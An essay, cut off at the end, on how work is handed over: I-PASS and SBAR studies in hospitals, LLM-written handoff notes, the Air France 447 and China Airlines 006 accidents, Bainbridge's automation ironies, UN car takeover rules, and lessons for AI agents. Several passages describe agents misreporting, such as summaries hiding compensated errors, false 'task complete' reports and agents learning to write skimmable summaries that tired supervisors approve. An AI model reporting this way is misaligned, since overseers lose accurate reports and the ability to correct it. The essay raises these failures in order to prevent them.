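I-PASS is a five-part checklist for handoff conversations, and each letter stands for one part. Its developers first tested it with residents (doctors training in a specialty) at the end of their shifts. AHRQ's *Tool*, a short guide for hospital staff, describes what each part contains. In the invented example below, a day doctor hands over a seven-year-old boy with asthma at 19:00.

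| Element | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable, unstable or a "watcher", meaning someone at raised risk of getting worse | Watcher |
| Patient summary | Why the patient came in, what has happened since and the plan | Asthma attack this morning; breathing more easily since he started steroids and inhaled salbutamol every two hours |
| Action list | Tasks, each with a time and an owner | Night doctor examines him at 20:00 and, if his breathing is still easy, gives salbutamol every three hours; checks his potassium result at 21:00 |
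| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What is going on, what might happen and what to do then | If he becomes drowsy or needs salbutamol every hour, call intensive care |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver sums up, asks questions and restates the tasks | Night doctor repeats the plan in her own words |

Suppose the night doctor repeats back that she will examine the boy at eight and then give salbutamol every three hours. The day doctor corrects her, saying that she should give it every three hours only if his breathing is still easy. She then asks what to do if his potassium is low, which salbutamol can cause, and he realises that he forgot to say. He could have written the condition about the boy's breathing in a note, but then he wouldn't have found out that she had missed it.

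The order is useful too. A night doctor may cover dozens of patients, and if each handoff starts with severity, she knows early whom to see first. The contingency plans matter most when the boy gets worse while the day doctor is asleep, because the night doctor can follow a plan that someone who knew him made calmly in advance.

SBAR, another common format, stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse phoning a doctor might say that a boy is breathless again, that he came in with asthma, that he seems to be getting worse and that the doctor should come now. The format suits calls in which the caller needs a decision. The basic version guides only the speaker, but in some variants the listener also reads the message back.

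### Fewer errors in nine hospitals

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, compared 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after pediatric residents adopted I-PASS. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events (harm that better care would have avoided) fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Handoffs took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient compared with 2.4.

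The study had no control group. If the hospitals had also hired more nurses or improved their prescribing software during those months, errors might have fallen anyway. Adverse events that nobody could have prevented, such as a reaction to a drug in a patient with no known allergy, hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100). This makes it less likely that errors fell for another reason, because the number should also have fallen if the later patients had been healthier or the researchers had searched less carefully. But a general improvement in care could still have reduced only preventable harm.

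Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals, and AHRQ reports that one of the other three had more errors afterwards. The rates of falls, medication errors and hospital infections did not change.

The hospitals introduced the checklist along with a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play for residents. Senior doctors also watched handoffs and gave feedback, and each hospital ran a campaign to change habits. An earlier study by the same group, which AHRQ also describes, suggests that the exact checklist may matter less than the changes made alongside it. After two children's wards adopted a different mnemonic, SIGNOUT?, errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions. The wards had also moved handoffs to a quiet, private room and merged the separate handoffs of junior and senior residents into one.

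### A larger study with weaker measurements

*Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) examined whether other hospitals could get the same results with less help. The study followed 32 hospitals between 2015 and 2017, of which 12 were community hospitals and 20 were academic. Most treated either children or adults in general medicine. External mentors coached each hospital, but the hospitals paid for their own staff.

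Residents reported 47% fewer harmful events that they blamed on a handoff. Major events fell from 1.7 to 0.9 per resident per year, and minor ones from 17.5 to 9.3. Observers found that 66% of spoken handoffs usually or always included all five elements, up from 20%. The receiver's synthesis improved most in quality, with observers rating it very good or excellent in 31% of cases before the programme and 83% after.

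These counts are weaker evidence than those from the nine hospitals, where trained nurses searched patients' records for errors. In the larger study, residents reported events from memory in a monthly survey, and only 58.6% responded. The residents also knew that their hospital had just improved its handoffs. A resident who has received a complete handoff may be less inclined to blame it when a patient gets worse. Starmer and colleagues point out that the decline was similar in size to those in their earlier studies, which used more thorough methods.

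The hospitals were not typical either, because a committee chose them from 80 applicants, partly for their institutional support and the strength of their teams. Several of the researchers hold shares in a company that trains hospitals to use I-PASS, but they designed the study before the company existed, and statisticians with no stake in the company analysed the data.

### What AHRQ makes of the evidence

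AHRQ looked for studies from 2013 to mid-2024 that measured patient outcomes of structured handoffs within a hospital unit. It found 13, of which four were randomised and nearly all came from teaching hospitals. Most tested the checklist together with training or other changes. Of the 12 handoff formats it considered, only I-PASS and SBAR were examined in more than one study.

AHRQ has moderate certainty that I-PASS improves patient safety. The rating would have been low based on study design alone, but the reviewers raised it because there are good theoretical reasons to expect structured handoffs to work, similar practices help in fields such as aviation, and the studies described well how and where hospitals had introduced I-PASS. Neither of the two randomised I-PASS trials found a significant effect on patients, and studies by other researchers have found benefits less often than studies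 by its developers.

The outside researchers may have used measures that were too insensitive to detect a benefit. Some counted deaths or days in hospital, which depend mostly on how ill the patients are. If better handoffs prevented a late dose of painkiller for 50 patients but prevented no deaths, a count of deaths would miss a benefit that a count of errors would show. Some hospitals also left out parts of the original training, so they may have tested a weaker programme.

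AHRQ has low certainty in the evidence that SBAR works. An earlier review found no benefit in a third of the SBAR studies. A second review found that after training, staff followed the format much more closely in classroom tests, but studies on real wards reported only small to moderate gains. In a randomised trial in seven German intensive care wards, doctors used either a tablet checklist based on SBAR or one on unrelated matters such as insurance. Patients whose doctors used the SBAR checklist had better organ function on their first day, but deaths, length of stay and readmissions did not differ significantly between the groups.

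### Better handoffs without better outcomes

Stenquist and colleagues adapted I-PASS for orthopaedic surgery and scored 705 written handoffs. Eight of nine elements had improved 18 months later, but readmissions, infections, blood clots and delirium did not change significantly among nearly 2,000 patients. The researchers suggest that their sample may have been too small, or their programme too limited, to show a benefit.

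The researchers also acknowledge that they scored whether a handoff contained the right elements, and could not tell whether its contents were accurate. A plan to stop antibiotics on Tuesday would get full marks even if the surgeon wanted them to continue until Friday. Contingency plans became less common over time, perhaps because most of the patients were stable. Staff labelled only 1.6% of patients as watchers. The researchers think this is too few, and note that no field of medicine has a formal definition of the term. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine*, an audit at a Sudanese hospital, also measured compliance with I-PASS and found that 21.6% of the first handoffs stated how ill the patient was.

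Even a complete and accurate note doesn't help if the night doctor doesn't read it. Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, interviewed 13 clinicians about a written I-PASS form that staff used 45% of the time and dropped when the project ended. Several preferred the chat function in the hospital's records system because it let a colleague confirm that a message had arrived. One had written recommendations in the form that the night staff did not carry out. Others objected to filling in a form for every patient, including stable ones. The project still made the clinicians think harder about what the night staff needed to know, and some began to send handoffs by chat that they would not have sent before.

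### Is changing doctors itself dangerous?

The I-PASS studies compare different ways of handing over, while a German trial compared handing over with not handing over. *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (Meersch and colleagues, 2022) reports on 1,817 adults having major surgery who were randomly assigned either to keep the same anaesthetist or to have another take over during the operation. Within 30 days, 30% of the handover group and 33% of the other group had died, returned to hospital or suffered a serious complication. The difference was not statistically significant, and the result is compatible with anything from 6.8 percentage points fewer bad outcomes after a handover to 1.9 points more.

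None of the 12 hospitals used a standard handover protocol. In a talk summarised by Rethinking Clinical Trials, the lead researcher said the team told the anaesthetists what information to pass on but not how. The trial also left out nights and weekends, when tired staff might hand over less well.

Studies of existing hospital records, by contrast, have linked changes of anaesthetist to worse outcomes. In *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026) combined 13 of these studies with the German trial, covering more than a million patients. Patients whose anaesthetist changed had a 44% higher risk of death or serious complications in hospital. But results varied widely between studies, and some found no added risk, so the 44% figure is a poor guide to the risk at any particular hospital.

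The randomised trial is better evidence on whether the handover causes the harm. Operations with complications often take longer, so the anaesthetist's shift is more likely to end before they do. Most of the record-based studies adjusted for the length of the operation and the patient's health, but they could not adjust for everything that went wrong during surgery. Random assignment avoids this problem because it determines who gets a handover regardless of how the operation is going.

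A handover can also help, because it replaces a tired anaesthetist with a fresh one. The new anaesthetist can see the patient's pulse and blood pressure on monitors, and the surgeons, who know what has happened so far, are usually still in the room. A night doctor on a ward has much less information. An AI agent that replaces another may be in a similar position to the anaesthetist if it can inspect every file and run every test, but closer to the night doctor's position if the task depends on what a customer said in a phone call.

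### When a language model writes the note

Hospitals have begun to use language models to draft handoff notes. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system based on Meta's Llama 2, trained and tested on 1,600 patient records from a New York emergency department. The system wrote notes for the wards about to admit the patients. Three emergency physicians compared 50 of its notes with notes written by doctors, and preferred the doctors' notes on every measure of quality.

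*Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, July 2026) reported the opposite result for a shorter task. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize a patient's history and current complaint in one sentence. Emergency physicians compared its sentence with a doctor's in 99 cases, without knowing which was which, and preferred the model's in 50 and the doctor's in 38, with 11 ties.

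| Study | Measure (out of 5) | Model | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartman and colleagues | Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Hartman and colleagues | Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Hartman and colleagues | Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Golchini and colleagues | Accuracy | 4.18 | 3.40 |
| Golchini and colleagues | Completeness | 3.69 | 3.25 |
| Golchini and colleagues | Clinical usefulness | 3.88 | 3.21 |

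The tasks in the two studies were too different to show that models overtook doctors between 2024 and 2026. A one-sentence summary covers only the beginning of the "P" in I-PASS, without a list of tasks or a plan for the night. The 2026 comparison also favoured the model, because reviewers checked both sentences against the hospital notes the model had used, whereas the doctor had also spoken to the patient. If the doctor included a new symptom that the patient had mentioned but nobody had recorded in those notes, the doctor's sentence would look unsupported. Golchini and colleagues therefore describe the model's lead as a likely upper bound.

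In this work, GPT-4o sometimes presented a long-standing condition as a new complaint, or an old test result as one from the current visit, when it had no examples to follow. Giving it examples from similar cases made these errors much rarer but did not eliminate them. A wrong date can be as dangerous as an invented fact, because the next doctor may not order a heart scan if a reassuring one from last year appears to be from today.

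Omissions were a bigger problem than inventions in the New York notes. Reviewers thought the few invented details posed little or no risk, but they gave the model's notes the second-worst safety score in 8.7% of ratings for completeness and 7.3% of ratings for logic. No doctor's note scored that low on either. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study from January 2026, likewise found that physicians complained more often about missing or confusing information than about invented facts. One summary did, however, change a patient's "moderate" heart valve disease to "severe". Omissions may be harder to spot than invented facts, which can look odd to a reader who knows the case.

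Automatic scoring alone would have hidden the difference in quality. Hartman and colleagues used software to compare both sets of notes with corrected reference versions, and the model's notes scored much higher than the doctors'. But the model had learned from notes that the researchers had corrected in the same way, so a close match in wording was expected. Physicians who judged the notes for usefulness and safety rated the doctors' notes higher.

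Developers are nevertheless building software to write and check handover notes. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system that drafts nurses' handover documents at three hospitals in Taiwan. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) reports on models that check SBAR notes for missing items. One of them classified about 76% of the notes correctly, but the notes were all artificial, because hospitals rarely share real ones. Such a checker may detect that a note lacks an allergy section, but it cannot detect from the note alone that the patient mentioned an allergy nobody wrote down.

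### Which parts an AI agent can use

The first four elements of I-PASS can go into a written note, and coding agents already leave one another structured notes. Severity needs a clearer definition than hospitals have given it. An agent could call a task "stable" if nothing will get worse while the task waits, a "watcher" if something needs checking by a certain time, and "unstable" if harm is already growing. The half-finished copy of 1,000 customer records is stable if the company has set no date for deleting the old system, and a watcher if the deletion is due on Friday.

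*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on who should write which part of a handover report. Thirteen people looked after simulated patients in different rooms, fetching medicines and passing on messages, and then wrote a report for a successor. The researchers estimated that a report combining the system's log with the worker's account would save a median of 549 units of search effort, against 159 for the worker's account alone.

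The log had almost no errors, while the workers often misremembered names and places. But on average 35% of what they wrote was know-how missing from the log, such as advice to deal with one patient at a time. The harness should therefore supply the list of completed and remaining steps where it can, and the agent should focus on contingency plans and the approaches it has ruled out. For the customer records, a useful plan might be "If the new system already has this customer, skip the record and don't overwrite it."

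No successor used the reports in this experiment, so the savings are only estimates. The best way to combine the log and the worker's account also depends on the model. With the small GPT-4.1 mini, comparing the two fact by fact produced far less misinformation than asking for a summary of both. With the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, asking for a summary worked about as well.

Agents avoid some of the hospitals' difficulties. A harness can reject a note with an empty field, and it can place the note in the successor's context window so the successor doesn't have to look for it. Neither measure ensures that the note is accurate, and rejecting empty fields may encourage an agent to fill them with guesses.

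The fifth element, synthesis by the receiver, needs someone who knows the task and can correct the receiver. If the first agent has crashed, its successor can still restate the plan and compare it with the log and the files. This may reveal a contradiction, but not a condition that nobody recorded. The successor should therefore explain what it intends to do while the first agent can still correct it. It should also answer the first agent's questions about particular situations, such as what it will do if a record arrives with two different addresses, because a model can repeat a note correctly and still misapply it.

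In a hospital, this exchange also clearly marks when responsibility passes from one doctor to the other. Software needs an explicit rule for this. The rule could let the new agent change files only after its summary has passed the check, and remove the old agent's permission at the same moment. When a person takes over, the conversation can be much like the one between two doctors, if the agent stays available until the person has no more questions.

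## Air France 447, 2009: an autopilot gives control back to its crew

Early on 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when its autopilot disconnected. The two copilots in the cockpit had to fly by hand without knowing why. They could only read their instruments, some of which were wrong, whereas a doctor who takes over a ward can question the doctor who is leaving. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

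Searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed almost two years after the crash. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, reconstructs the flight almost second by second. Some gaps remain because the recorders did not store the speed shown on the flying pilot's display.

### From a blocked tube to a stall

The A330 measures its airspeed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them that night, a fault that usually clears by itself within a minute or two. When the speed readings no longer matched, the autopilot disconnected, and so did the autothrust, which controls engine power.

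The flight control rules also changed. On an A330, computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under the usual rules, called normal law, the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In a stall, the angle at which the wings meet the air (the angle of attack) is too steep, and the wings lose lift. When the computers lost reliable airspeed readings, they switched to a form of "alternate law", which lacks this protection. The stick now controlled roll directly, but it still raised and lowered the nose much as before.

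The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier. The less experienced copilot was flying, and the other was monitoring.

| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The flying pilot says "I have the controls", corrects a roll to the right and raises the nose |
| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 13–20 s | He reads out warning messages in no clear order |
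| 31 s | The left speed display is correct again; the aircraft is climbing and has lost about 50 knots |
| 45 s | He begins calling the captain |
| 46 s | A stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds; the flying pilot selects full power and raises the nose |
| 1 min 32 s | The other copilot takes control, and the flying pilot takes it back almost at once |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
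| 4 min 23 s | The recordings end |

The aircraft lost speed as it climbed, and at about 38,000 feet it was too slow to stay up. The flying pilot mostly kept pulling the nose up as it fell. Shortly before the disconnection, the crew had selected a slower speed, so the autothrust had reduced engine power, and the power stayed locked at that setting when the autothrust disconnected. This left the engines turning at 84% of their reference speed, when level flight needed 95%. The setting had been sensible while the autothrust could still raise it. The flying pilot released the lock within about 20 seconds, but by then the aircraft was climbing steeply.

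The left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds and the right one for 61 seconds at most. Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise without straying far from their flight path, and the BEA concludes that such events were not dangerous as long as speed, pitch and thrust stayed as they were. A crew that kept pitch and thrust roughly unchanged would probably have had its speed readings back before it worked out what was wrong.

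### What the displays left out

Several of the aircraft's computers had detected the problem. A check specifically for the blockage of more than one Pitot probe triggered the change of control law. But each computer reported only the effects on its own functions. The crew saw messages about the autopilot, the autothrust and the lost protections, but none indicated that the airspeed readings were unreliable. The screen had room for seven lines, and its messages kept changing. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that flying too fast was the danger.

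Both copilots noticed that the speeds were wrong and said so. They never connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, perhaps because so many other things also appeared to have failed.

The flight director, a display with two bars that show a pilot where to steer, may also have made matters worse. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings became unreliable and came back automatically whenever two readings agreed again, whereas the crew would have had to switch the autopilot back on. Four seconds before the long stall warning, the bars reappeared with a target climb rate of 1,400 feet per minute, and they stayed for almost a minute. The BEA cannot prove that the pilot followed them, but his inputs were close to them at times. It recommended that the European regulator consider requiring crews to switch the bars back on manually.

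The stall warning also had a flaw that made it stop while the aircraft was deep in the stall. The computers ignored the angle of attack when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. No display showed the angle of attack, so the crew had no easy way to see that the aircraft was still stalled when the warning stopped.

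Another alarm, which signals that the aircraft has left its selected altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. Neither copilot ever mentioned the stall warning, and they may not have recognised it amid the noise.

### Surprise and training

The BEA considers the copilots' surprise a normal reaction for any crew. Cruise flight is slow and uneventful, and their attention was on the turbulence ahead. The flying pilot's first pull on the stick is fairly easy to explain, since his display had just shown a false loss of about 300 feet. It is harder to explain why he kept pulling. He may have been concentrating on keeping the wings level, or he may have feared that the aircraft was too fast. The BEA lists several other possibilities without choosing one.

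To find out how much depended on these particular pilots, the investigators looked at other flights that had lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. None of those crews carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and almost all who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. A more typical crew might therefore also have failed to respond correctly. However, the comparison does not explain Flight 447's prolonged climb, because the other crews stayed near their flight path.

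Both copilots had practised responding to unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator a few months earlier. But the exercise simulated a failure just after take-off, when the right pitch and power settings are different from those at high altitude, and some Air France pilots recalled that it produced no warning messages. The copilots also knew the failure was coming, so the exercise could not prepare them for the shock. Neither had trained to handle this failure or to fly by hand at high altitude.

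The captain's return was a second handover, and it also failed. He had not seen the climb, and when he came back the aircraft was near the altitude at which he had left it but falling fast. The other copilot told him they had "tried everything". To diagnose the stall, the captain needed to know what had happened in the previous 90 seconds, but his colleagues didn't understand it themselves and there was no time for questions. An AI agent that asks a person for help only after an hour of failed repairs puts them in a similar position, and the repairs may also have changed the original problem.

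### China Airlines 006: a problem the autopilot was hiding

The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected suddenly while the aircraft was still in good condition. In an accident 24 years earlier, the autopilot stayed on too long. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) describes a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles on 19 February 1985. At about 10:10, at 41,000 feet, the outermost engine on the right wing stopped responding. According to the aircraft's logbook, it had also lost thrust on two earlier flights that week.

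When an engine on the right fails, the engines on the left push the nose round to the right. A pilot corrects this mainly with the rudder, the movable surface on the tail. The 747's autopilot could not use the rudder, only the surfaces on the wings. These could hold off the resulting roll but did little to stop the nose swinging, and they became less effective as the aircraft slowed. For about four minutes the crew worked on the engine and tried to arrange a descent, leaving the autopilot to keep the wings level.

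The first officer then looked up and saw that the aircraft was banking slightly to the right. The captain switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster, but this also removed the correction the autopilot had been making. The aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud. All three attitude indicators, the instruments that show how an aircraft is tilted, showed the same tilt, but it was so extreme that the captain and first officer thought the instruments had failed. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, once he could see the horizon. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

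The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. According to a case study on the website Code7700, these findings may not fully explain how two experienced pilots missed so much, and jet lag may be part of the explanation. The NTSB mentioned jet lag but did not count it as a cause.

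The crew had some warning, since the instruments showed the falling speed and the dead engine, and the captain himself chose when to take over. But the aircraft's steadiness was misleading because it depended on a correction that was about to disappear. Two years before the accident, Bainbridge had warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for its effects, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. She concluded that an automatic system should also monitor what it controls for unusual movements, and that when the system fails, it should fail obviously.

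### The hardest moments with the least practice

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar factories. Designers there automated whatever they could and left the rest to human operators, whose main job became watching the machine and taking over when something went wrong. She called the results ironies because they were the opposite of what the designers intended.

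She first argues that operators lose skills they do not use. An experienced operator adjusts a process smoothly in a few steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. An expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over because something is wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual. Their knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and classroom teaching alone does little to maintain it.

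An operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge observed that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds must act on very little information. Watching continuously doesn't solve the problem, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens.

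The pilot flying Air France 447 had logged 368 hours in the previous six months, but only 18 take-offs and 16 landings. Most of those hours were in cruise, where the autopilot normally flies. The BEA says that training had not made up for the lack of hand-flying at high altitude, which is the same point Bainbridge makes.

Bainbridge recommends that a system shut down automatically where shutting down is easy and cheap, so that nobody has to take over in a hurry. Where it isn't, as with an aircraft in the air, operators can gain time with a few actions that they have practised until they can do them without thinking. Operators should also control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate every fault, they should learn general strategies as well as fixed responses.

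She was sceptical of relying on written procedures because they cannot cover every event. She noted that companies train operators to follow instructions, then expect them to supply the intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, arguing that procedures, training and automation work only because people adapt them to circumstances. For example, the procedure for unreliable airspeed was technically adequate but useless until someone in the cockpit recognised that it applied.

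### Making sure that exactly one pilot has control

Like officers on a ship's bridge, pilots need a definite moment at which control passes. They mark it with a short spoken exchange called a positive exchange of flight controls. In the version the US Federal Aviation Administration teaches, the pilot giving up control says "You have the flight controls". The other pilot takes hold and answers "I have the flight controls", and the first pilot repeats "You have the flight controls", usually after a glance to check. The first pilot keeps flying until the other answers, so someone is always flying the aircraft, even if the offer wasn't heard.

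Air France had a shorter version, in which a pilot announced that he was taking the controls or handing them over. The copilots followed it when the autopilot disconnected. The flying pilot said "I have the controls" and his colleague acknowledged it. A minute and a half later, the monitoring copilot said "controls to the left", took control and moved his stick fully to the left, but the flying pilot took control back without announcing it. The recorder shows both of them moving their sticks at the same time near the end of the flight.

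The cockpit's design made such confusion more likely, because each pilot has a small stick at his own side and can't easily see how the other is moving his. Similarly, in software, a person who starts editing a file usually can't see that an agent is about to save its own version. Here too, the harness should enforce the handover by moving the permission to make changes between them, but the person must be able to order the agent to stop at any time.

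The autopilot could not take part in such an exchange. It disconnected whether or not anyone was ready, and the pilot spoke only afterwards. The safer rule, which regulators have applied to cars, is that a machine keeps working until the person taking over has accepted control.

### Cars that ask the driver to take over

UN Regulation No. 157 sets rules for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the person in the driver's seat does something else. Countries adopted it in 2020 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The car must monitor whether the driver is in the seat, belted and awake enough to take over.

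When the system can't continue, it issues a "transition demand", a signal for the driver to resume control. If the reason is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the system must give the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. For an unexpected problem, it must give the demand as soon as it detects the need. It keeps driving while it waits, and must intensify the signal within four seconds. If the driver hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows down and stops with its hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this, unless the car or the system has a severe failure.

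At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Whether ten seconds is long enough depends on what the driver has to do. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, most of them in simulators, and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when there was no urgency, and their times ranged from about 2 to about 26 seconds.

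Drivers can take the wheel quickly and still drive badly. *"Take over!"* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared drivers who were warned five seconds before reaching an obstacle with drivers who were warned seven seconds before. Those with five seconds decided faster, but their decisions were generally worse. *Transition to manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. Participants in such experiments also know they are testing a self-driving car, and they have usually been in it for less than an hour. Like the pilots in the Air France simulator sessions, they are unlikely to be as surprised as someone who has used the system every day for a year.

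The ten-second minimum keeps the car from ending its wait for a slow driver too soon, but it doesn't delay a driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds, before noticing the lorry alongside. The regulation guards against switching the system off by accident, but a deliberate takeover has to work at any time, because the driver may have seen a danger that the car hasn't detected.

Regulation No. 157 covers only cars with a driver who can take over. Regulation No. 171 covers assistance systems whose drivers must supervise throughout and so always remain responsible. The UN forum for vehicle rules set June 2026 as its target for adopting a broader regulation on automated driving, including vehicles without a driver. New UN regulations take at least six months after formal notification to enter into force, so in late 2026 No. 157 still set the terms on which a car may hand back control. The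 United States does not apply these UN regulations.

### What an agent should do before a person takes over

An AI agent should warn the person before it reaches its limit. This is easiest when the limit is known in advance, like the end of the motorway for the car. An agent often has similar information, such as that its permission to use a database expires at 17:00 or that its budget will run out in about 50 steps. Other limits show up only as a trend. Suppose the new system sometimes rejects a record from the agent copying 1,000 customer records, but usually accepts it when the agent sends it again. If one record in 100 needs a second attempt at the start and one in five by record 600, the agent should report the change while it can still cope.

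The agent should also say what it has been compensating for. A progress report of "600 records copied, no errors" would be true but would hide the problem, just as the China Airlines aircraft's level flight hid the autopilot's corrections. A person who took over and sent each record only once would lose about one in five. A better report would be: "I have been resending rejected records. The share rejected has risen from 1% to 20%, and I don't know why." The agent should also list any temporary settings, such as a duplicate check it has switched off, because these may become dangerous when nobody is adjusting them, as the locked engine power did.

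The handover report should give the cause before the consequences. If the agent doesn't know the cause, it should say so, since a person who reads ten error messages may otherwise assume ten separate faults. If the agent stopped because its information is unreliable, any advice based on that information should disappear from the screen until the person asks for it again. The Air France crew, for example, might have been better off without the flight director's bars.

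Finally, the person taking over needs time to understand the work. Unlike a flight, most of an agent's tasks can be paused. Copying customer records can wait until Monday, for example, so the agent should stop at a point where nothing is half done and let the person read the files first. Bainbridge's operators took up to half an hour to get a feel for a plant they already knew, and a person who has never seen the agent's work may need longer.

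Some tasks can't wait, such as answering customers during a power cut. In these cases the agent should keep working within its limits until the person accepts the handover, as Regulation No. 157 requires of a car. The operator also has to decide in advance what the agent will do if nobody answers, because stopping can be harmful too, as the robotaxi company Cruise found in 2023. If the agent might be doing damage itself, the person must be able to stop it at once and learn the details afterwards.

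### Whether AI agents wear down the people who supervise them

A good warning is of little use to a person who no longer knows how to do the work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise agents approve request after request until they stop reading closely. They also do less of the underlying work, so they lose the knowledge needed to spot a mistake or take over, and beginners may never acquire it.

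The paper cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions save time and are often right, but a programmer who relies on them has only a rough idea of the code. That may not be enough to finish a repair if the agent stops halfway through.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that the problem could reinforce itself, though they do not measure this. Developers use people's approvals to judge and train agents. A tired supervisor is more likely to approve a confident, easily skimmed summary, so agents may learn to write more of them. This would be especially harmful in a handover, because such summaries leave out awkward details that the successor needs.

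The proposed remedies fall to both developers and employers. Developers could have an agent ask people for their own view before showing its recommendation, or group related actions so that people can review them together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate supervisors and have them regularly do some of the work without AI. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output to check whether anyone notices.

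The paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results to assess, while an agent acts, and its user has to follow a whole plan as it unfolds. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but point out that a tired person may not read an explanation and that a wrong explanation may mislead. The third is that well-aligned agents will make supervision unnecessary. They respond that nobody has demonstrated this, and that current laws require human oversight anyway.

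The first reply is the least secure. Agents do differ from search engines, but there is still little evidence that using agents erodes skill. Some of it is self-reported, and the brain measurements the paper cites come from people writing essays with a chatbot. Neither shows how well someone takes over a task from an agent after a year of supervising it. Older research on automation makes a decline plausible but doesn't establish how large it will be. A decline may also matter less in work that can pause, since a programmer with a free afternoon can relearn much more than a pilot with 46 seconds.

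Bainbridge would probably have objected to the planted errors. She warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. Employers could reduce this risk by using old tasks instead of live ones, or by revealing each planted error soon afterwards so that supervisors don't count it against the agent.

Regular practice also costs money, because it means paying people to do work that an agent does faster. But the cost can be modest. In the customer-records example, an employee might copy 20 records by hand before the agent starts. She would then know what a normal record looks like and how the new system responds to a duplicate, so she would find it strange when the agent reported that it was resending one record in five.

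## A paid invoice with no receipt sent: taking over after an irreversible step

A pause gives a successor time to read the files, but it doesn't reverse what the first agent has already done. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to pay one outstanding invoice and send its receipt. The agent picks invoice INV-42, the user confirms the choice and the payment goes through. Another model takes over before the agent has sent the receipt.

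If the successor starts again from the user's request, it will pay twice, because the request still includes the payment. If it notices the payment and reports that the task is complete, the report is false, because the receipt has not been sent. It also must not pay a different invoice that looks more urgent. The user's choice of INV-42 became binding when they confirmed it, before any money moved.

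The successor should do only the residual task, which is the work left given what is already fixed. Here it must send the receipt for INV-42 and check that it arrived. Deng and colleagues use the term "commitment frontier" for a point in a task where some progress is fixed and other work is still open.

In this example the successor knows that the payment succeeded, but after a crash it might not know. Database engineers developed tools for this situation decades before anyone built AI agents, and most of the newer methods combine or extend them.

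### Writing down the intention first

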